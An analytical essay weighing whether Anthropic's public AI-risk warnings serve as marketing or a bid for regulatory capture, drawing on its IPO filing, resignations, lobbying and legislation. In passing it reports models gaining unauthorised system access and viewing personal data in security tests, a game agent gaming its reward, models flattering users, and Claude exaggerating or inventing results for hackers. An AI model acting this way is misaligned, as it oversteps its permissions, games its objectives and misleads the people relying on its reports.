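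American law makes a company liable for false or misleading statements in a prospectus. The State of AI argues that Anthropic could talk about existential risk with few consequences before the filing, but that risk factors are legal representations to people deciding whether to buy shares. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have invented them, especially the specific facts. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security tests, and that one had found a password, taken administrator access and viewed someone's personal information. It also said it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

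The length of the section is much weaker evidence of sincerity. Investors can sue over a danger that a company left out but can rarely complain about one it described, so lawyers have good reason to list everything. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes extinction risk seriously, read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary, and tried to sound like a normal company. If danger impressed investors, one would expect Anthropic to have emphasised it when selling them shares. It did promote the power of its AI, however. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic said it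 needed to keep up with its rivals.

The prospectus therefore only partly supports the marketing theory. Anthropic promoted to investors the same ability it warns about, but stressed the profits and left most of the danger to the risk section. The share sale still succeeded. The warnings may have attracted buyers, or buyers may have bought in spite of them or without reading them.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

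AI ethicists add that the warnings do harm even when they don't help sell anything. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two forms of the same hype, because both assume the technology is immensely powerful. After an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Bender and three colleagues, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wrote that the letter's talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Marx gives environmental damage as an example of a harm that gets overlooked.

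In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument. Its premises are that attention is scarce, that warnings of catastrophe take some of it from present harms, and that those harms deserve it more. The last premise depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, so a critic has to judge the danger before making the argument and can't use the argument to show that the danger is unreal.

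Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the premise that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

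This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which frightened readers forget about bias or lost jobs. It is less useful against a version about institutions, because the experiments did not study them. A reader can see a headline about extinction and still worry about other things, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a fixed budget, so talk of extinction could still displace other subjects there.

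### The defence, and Jacob Coxon's resignation

Anthropic's defenders reply that people worried about dangerous AI long before anyone had a chatbot to sell. This is true, so companies did not invent the worry to sell their products. But they could still use it for that purpose. Even Altman's 2015 warning came in the same year that he helped found OpenAI.

They also point to the airline comparison. By the 1930s, airlines kept danger out of their advertising and avoided even pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work, according to research by the historian Richard Popp that Gioino describes. Companies seldom tell customers that their product may kill them. But a nervous passenger can avoid the danger by staying at home, while a firm that refuses to buy Claude is no safer from an AI catastrophe and may fall behind competitors that did buy it. Warnings about humanity's future may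 therefore put off fewer customers than the comparison suggests. It applies better to disclosures about how Claude might mistreat the company that uses it.

Another reply is that warnings feed public hostility to AI, which no AI company would want. Platformer's columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees that AI executives helped to create the hostility. But in August 2026 Amodei instead attributed it to the industry's failure to deliver enough benefits. If he is right, the warnings harm Anthropic less than this defence implies.

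On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

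Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a post accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic was unlikely to make him money. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A company that markets itself as the careful one is unlikely to have chosen that message weeks before filing to sell shares.

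Sceptics were not persuaded. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) called the wider alarm a billionaire campaign to profit from panic, and Serazio replied, correctly, that a sincere warning could still work as a sales pitch. But Coxon's testimony is evidence against the stronger claim that Anthropic's staff know the fears are false and repeat them for money. It is weaker evidence about why executives publicise particular findings, because a researcher who had worked there for four months may not have known.

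### The safety movement's own accusation

Some of the people most worried about AI also accuse Anthropic of using safety as marketing. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a three-sentence text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control and concentrate power. They accuse the company of using its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

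*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. They include the physicist Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who both regard extinction as a serious possibility. Steven Pinker, Marcus and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. A few signatories have competing interests, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Most are academics, authors and campaigners with no obvious commercial stake.

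The wording explains how such people could agree. The signatories assert only that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape control, not that the warning is correct. Someone who thinks the danger is real can object that Anthropic is making it worse, and someone who thinks it is exaggerated can object that the company doesn't act on its own words. Signing therefore doesn't amount to claiming that the risks are invented, and the long list of names is evidence of distrust in Anthropic rather than of agreement about AI.

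Outsiders can check the conduct behind the accusation. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's complaint that Anthropic pitched self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, which fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The center also objected that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. If a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff, as Amodei believes, they have reason to care when Anthropic weakens the promises behind it.

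Soares, who writes as So8res, thinks Anthropic's public warnings are too soft. His *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic. If Amodei thought that fear sold Anthropic's products, Cooper's question gave him an easy opportunity to use it.

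Soares reports that the leading companies usually defend themselves by saying they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors would. On this view, a cautious company has to stay at the frontier to have any influence, and it needs customers and capital to stay there. Mowshowitz finds the same position in Anthropic's prospectus, which he reads as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This is a coherent reason to build a technology while warning about it, but Soares answers that anyone who takes on that task has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the race. The defence also gives Anthropic a reason to keep racing however dangerous its models become, so customers and investors cannot treat its warnings as a sign that it will stop.

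## Are the warnings a bid for regulatory capture?

### The October 2025 exchange

The charge of regulatory capture became a public quarrel in October 2025, after Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech about his own fear of AI. Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark wrote that people who look closely at today's AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

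Clark gave several reasons for thinking so. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, showed more signs of awareness of its own situation than earlier models. Years earlier at OpenAI, he and Amodei had watched an AI agent in a boat-racing game ignore the finish line and drive in circles, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because this scored more points. He saw the same problem in language models that learn to please their users. AI systems had also begun to write parts of the tools that build their successors. He added that his worry did not depend on whether the systems were conscious.

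Clark's requests were modest. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to force companies to share data on jobs, users' mental health and misbehaving models. None of this would stop a competitor from releasing anything. But he also remarked that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". A suspicious reader could take that as a plan to exploit fear, but Clark concluded that transparency rules should be in place before the crisis came.

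Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day by accusing Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said the rules could prevent a restrictive reaction like the one against nuclear power.

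LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman then called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and acknowledged that his venture capital firm had invested in the company. Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's political donations, and Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, endorsed Sacks (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Almost everyone in the argument had money or political influence at stake.

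Sacks was also defending a policy that Anthropic had helped to defeat. Earlier that year Republicans in Congress had proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The administration supported the ban and Anthropic opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Sacks argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow American companies in a race with China, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of using California to make law for the whole country. In November a leaked draft of an executive order against state AI laws repeated the capture charge in nearly the same words.

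Amodei replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that Anthropic had always preferred a single federal standard. He wrote that it had opposed the ten-year ban on state laws because Congress offered nothing to replace them, and that it had supported a California law because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

### Who pays under SB 53?

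A company that wanted to capture regulation would support rules that burden its rivals more than itself. California's SB 53 is a good test because Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly before it passed. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers. According to Amodei, it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption.

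Suppose, purely for illustration, that full compliance costs a company $5 million a year.

| Company | Annual revenue | Above the threshold? | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $50 million | No | None (10% without the exemption) |
| Anthropic in 2025 | $4.6 billion | Yes | 0.11% |
| Large open-weight developer | $100 billion | Yes | 0.005% |

The startup earns a tenth of the threshold, so it escapes the main duties. A small company would still have some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, if it trained a model with an exceptional amount of computing power. The open-weight developer has the same duties as Anthropic and can more easily afford them, because the threshold depends on revenue, not on whether anyone can download the model. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was using such laws against startups therefore does not fit SB 53 well.

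The law does give Anthropic some smaller advantages. A rival earning $600 million would pay about 0.8% of its revenue, more than seven times Anthropic's share. Anthropic had also already published much of what the law requires, so its extra costs were probably lower than those of a competitor that had published little. But these gains look too small to explain why a company would start a conflict with the White House.

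### Precedent, licensing and the espionage report

Critics have a better argument about what might follow such a law. Once a state requires reports on catastrophic risk, legislators can add compulsory audits and later a licence for each new model. A company with a large legal department would comply more easily than a small one. Regulators might also decide that some models are too dangerous to release as open weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Anthropic could then benefit from a law that did not harm its rivals when it passed.

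For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the AI industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, and nine mentioned control over the information that officials receive. Anthropic has both kinds of influence, since it chooses which of its findings to publish. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in policy debate after the Mythos announcement, most visibly in a White House that had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI. But the experts in Wei's study worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others, rather than to the excessive regulation that Sacks complains of.

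Anthropic did ask for stricter regulation over time. Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay that earlier measures were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible", and that Mythos had since put the risks beyond doubt. By then the company wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release. California also went further, though not as far as licensing models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that one bill Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 creates a register of AI auditors, and that neither of the state's two new laws requires developers to build in a "kill switch". The critics were right that Anthropic would ask for more than transparency. But a company that sincerely believed the danger was growing would also have asked for more, and outside tests had by then confirmed much of what Anthropic said about Mythos.

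In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases, and that the AI had done 80–90% of the work. Senator Chris Murphy quickly responded with an alarmed call for regulation. Yann LeCun told him he was "being played" by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as addresses and files, that would let others check its account or look for the same intruders.

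The complaint about evidence was fair, since a government can't responsibly legislate on an attack that only one company has described. LeCun's inference was weaker, because the hackers had misused a closed model. The incident exposed a failure of Anthropic's safeguards and gave no particular reason to restrict open models. Anthropic also admitted in the same report that Claude had often exaggerated its successes to the hackers and sometimes invented results, and this admission made the attack sound less impressive.

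### When the government believed the warnings

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from that model and the more powerful Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no practical way to separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and they stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

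Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration, which uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that a standard that strict would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

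Critics including LeCun and Sacks argued that Anthropic's talk of risk and regulation had helped to bring about the export ban, according to AI Brief's *FT asks whether Anthropic talked itself into an export ban* (2026). Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that the Financial Times counted words in Anthropic's and OpenAI's official statements, articles and social media posts in 2026. About five in every thousand of Anthropic's words were about risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. The count confirms that Anthropic warns more than its main rival, but it does not show that the warnings caused the ban.

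If LeCun and Sacks were right, the warnings were a very poor strategy for regulatory capture. The restriction applied only to Anthropic and left OpenAI's models on sale. The Chinese company Zhipu launched a competing open-weight model the next day, citing the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American AI, and its shares rose 33%. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that the valuations of both Anthropic and OpenAI depended on customers around the world. This outcome does not prove that Anthropic never sought regulatory capture, but it shows that a developer cannot count on fear to hurt only its competitors.

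### Open weights and the "DMV for AI"

In July, 25 companies signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic the only leading developer that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Sacks wrote that Anthropic would not stop until it could "kneecap open source". The investor Bill Gurley thought Anthropic was protecting its business model of charging customers for access to a model it controls.

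Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals or hostile governments. He instead wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones (a practice called distillation), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He declined to endorse the letter's view that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as a likely exception, because a virus can spread much faster than anyone can produce a vaccine.

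The denial is specific, and none of Anthropic's published proposals contradicts it. But all three measures could help the company. Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, so controls on chips and distillation would weaken some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* points out that the White House had accused one of them, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's own Fable model. A safety test could also exclude open models without naming them, by requiring safeguards that nobody could remove. Amodei said the tests should settle whether open models were riskier, so the outcome would depend heavily on who designed the tests. This is the best support for the theory of indirect capture, although Anthropic has also given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

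The argument resumed in August on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei posted a long reply, which Kahn (2026) summarises in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and favoured smaller ones, and that many of its proposals exempted developers with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing capacity.

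Sacks answered that a new regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and would delay models while China released its own. Kahn replied that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than Anthropic does at the federal level, and that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He conceded that large chains find compliance easier. His comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but competing with the leading AI companies costs billions of dollars, far more than opening a restaurant. With so few companies in the lead, even a modest regulatory barrier might keep another from joining them.

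Amodei's call in September to slow the whole industry raised a similar problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time. A general slowdown would benefit the leading company, whatever its reasons for proposing one.

### The leaked bill and the lobbying record

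On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would give the government limited power to block models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Developers could pay the outside evaluators who would check their models.

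Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the evaluators in Anthropic's draft could certify themselves and would need no licence. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Since the Commerce Department could never set its own safety standards, only Congress could strengthen the rules later.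 Hashim did praise the draft's sections on security and on AI that does AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look, and he defended the courts' role as a guard against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a mistake with advanced AI might be irreversible, so the government had to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He noted that the government had already done this to Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

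The Fable order may explain the draft. Anthropic had lost its best products overnight, on evidence it thought trivial, so it had good reason to want a judge to check the government's decisions. Hashim likewise reads the bill as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious administration. On that reading, Anthropic's caution is understandable, but the company's commercial interests also shaped a bill that it presented as safety legislation.

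Anthropic had tried to limit enforcement before this draft. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue over inadequate plans before any harm occurred. Anthropic argued that the field was too young for the state to dictate safety practices. It asked legislators to remove most of the enforcement that could occur before harm and to drop a proposed new agency, and they made most of the changes it wanted. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but that he was not certain, and Anthropic never formally endorsed it. Newsom vetoed the bill, which OpenAI and Meta had opposed outright.

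In 2025 Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act, saying its fines could endanger smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training. Sacks later made much the same complaint about Anthropic, and Clark's was no better founded. The charge that Anthropic has lobbied to weaken safety bills is therefore largely true. Anthropic did so partly in public letters, and it still ended up closer to supporting regulation than its main rivals did.

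### Too much regulation or too little?

Deregulation advocates and safety advocates can both understand Anthropic's position correctly and still be dissatisfied with it. Sacks compares its proposals with having no AI regulator, so moderate regulation will seem excessive to him. Hashim and Mowshowitz compare them with what would be needed to prevent a catastrophe that Anthropic considers possible, so moderate regulation will seem inadequate to them.

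Out of self-interest, a leading developer might want a single federal law strict enough to reassure the public and replace tougher state laws, but mild enough not to interfere with its own business. That motive would explain much of the record, including Anthropic's efforts to soften SB 1047, its support for the milder SB 53 and its draft bill. This theory is closer to the capture that the experts in Wei's study feared than to Sacks's version, because it predicts weak rules for everyone in the industry and no special burden on startups.

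The regulatory capture theory does not easily explain other parts of the record. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, even though the ban would have spared it the cost of complying with them, and it asked for exemptions that help smaller competitors. It also antagonized the administration whose approval it needed. A defender of the theory can explain each of these choices as an attempt to improve the company's reputation, but a theory that can explain every choice this way is hard to test. A company that was sincerely concerned, but believed it had to stay at the frontier to have any influence, would also have a mixed record.

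Provisions that would improve safety but hurt Anthropic, such as licences for evaluators and a power to halt a model before a court hearing, are a better test of the self-interest theory. The October draft contained neither. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November by Anthropic's chief executive, set out new principles for federal legislation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they met with a "chilly reception" outside the company. A revised bill that included both provisions would be good evidence against the self-interest theory, since Anthropic already knows from the Fable order how damaging it is to have a model halted.
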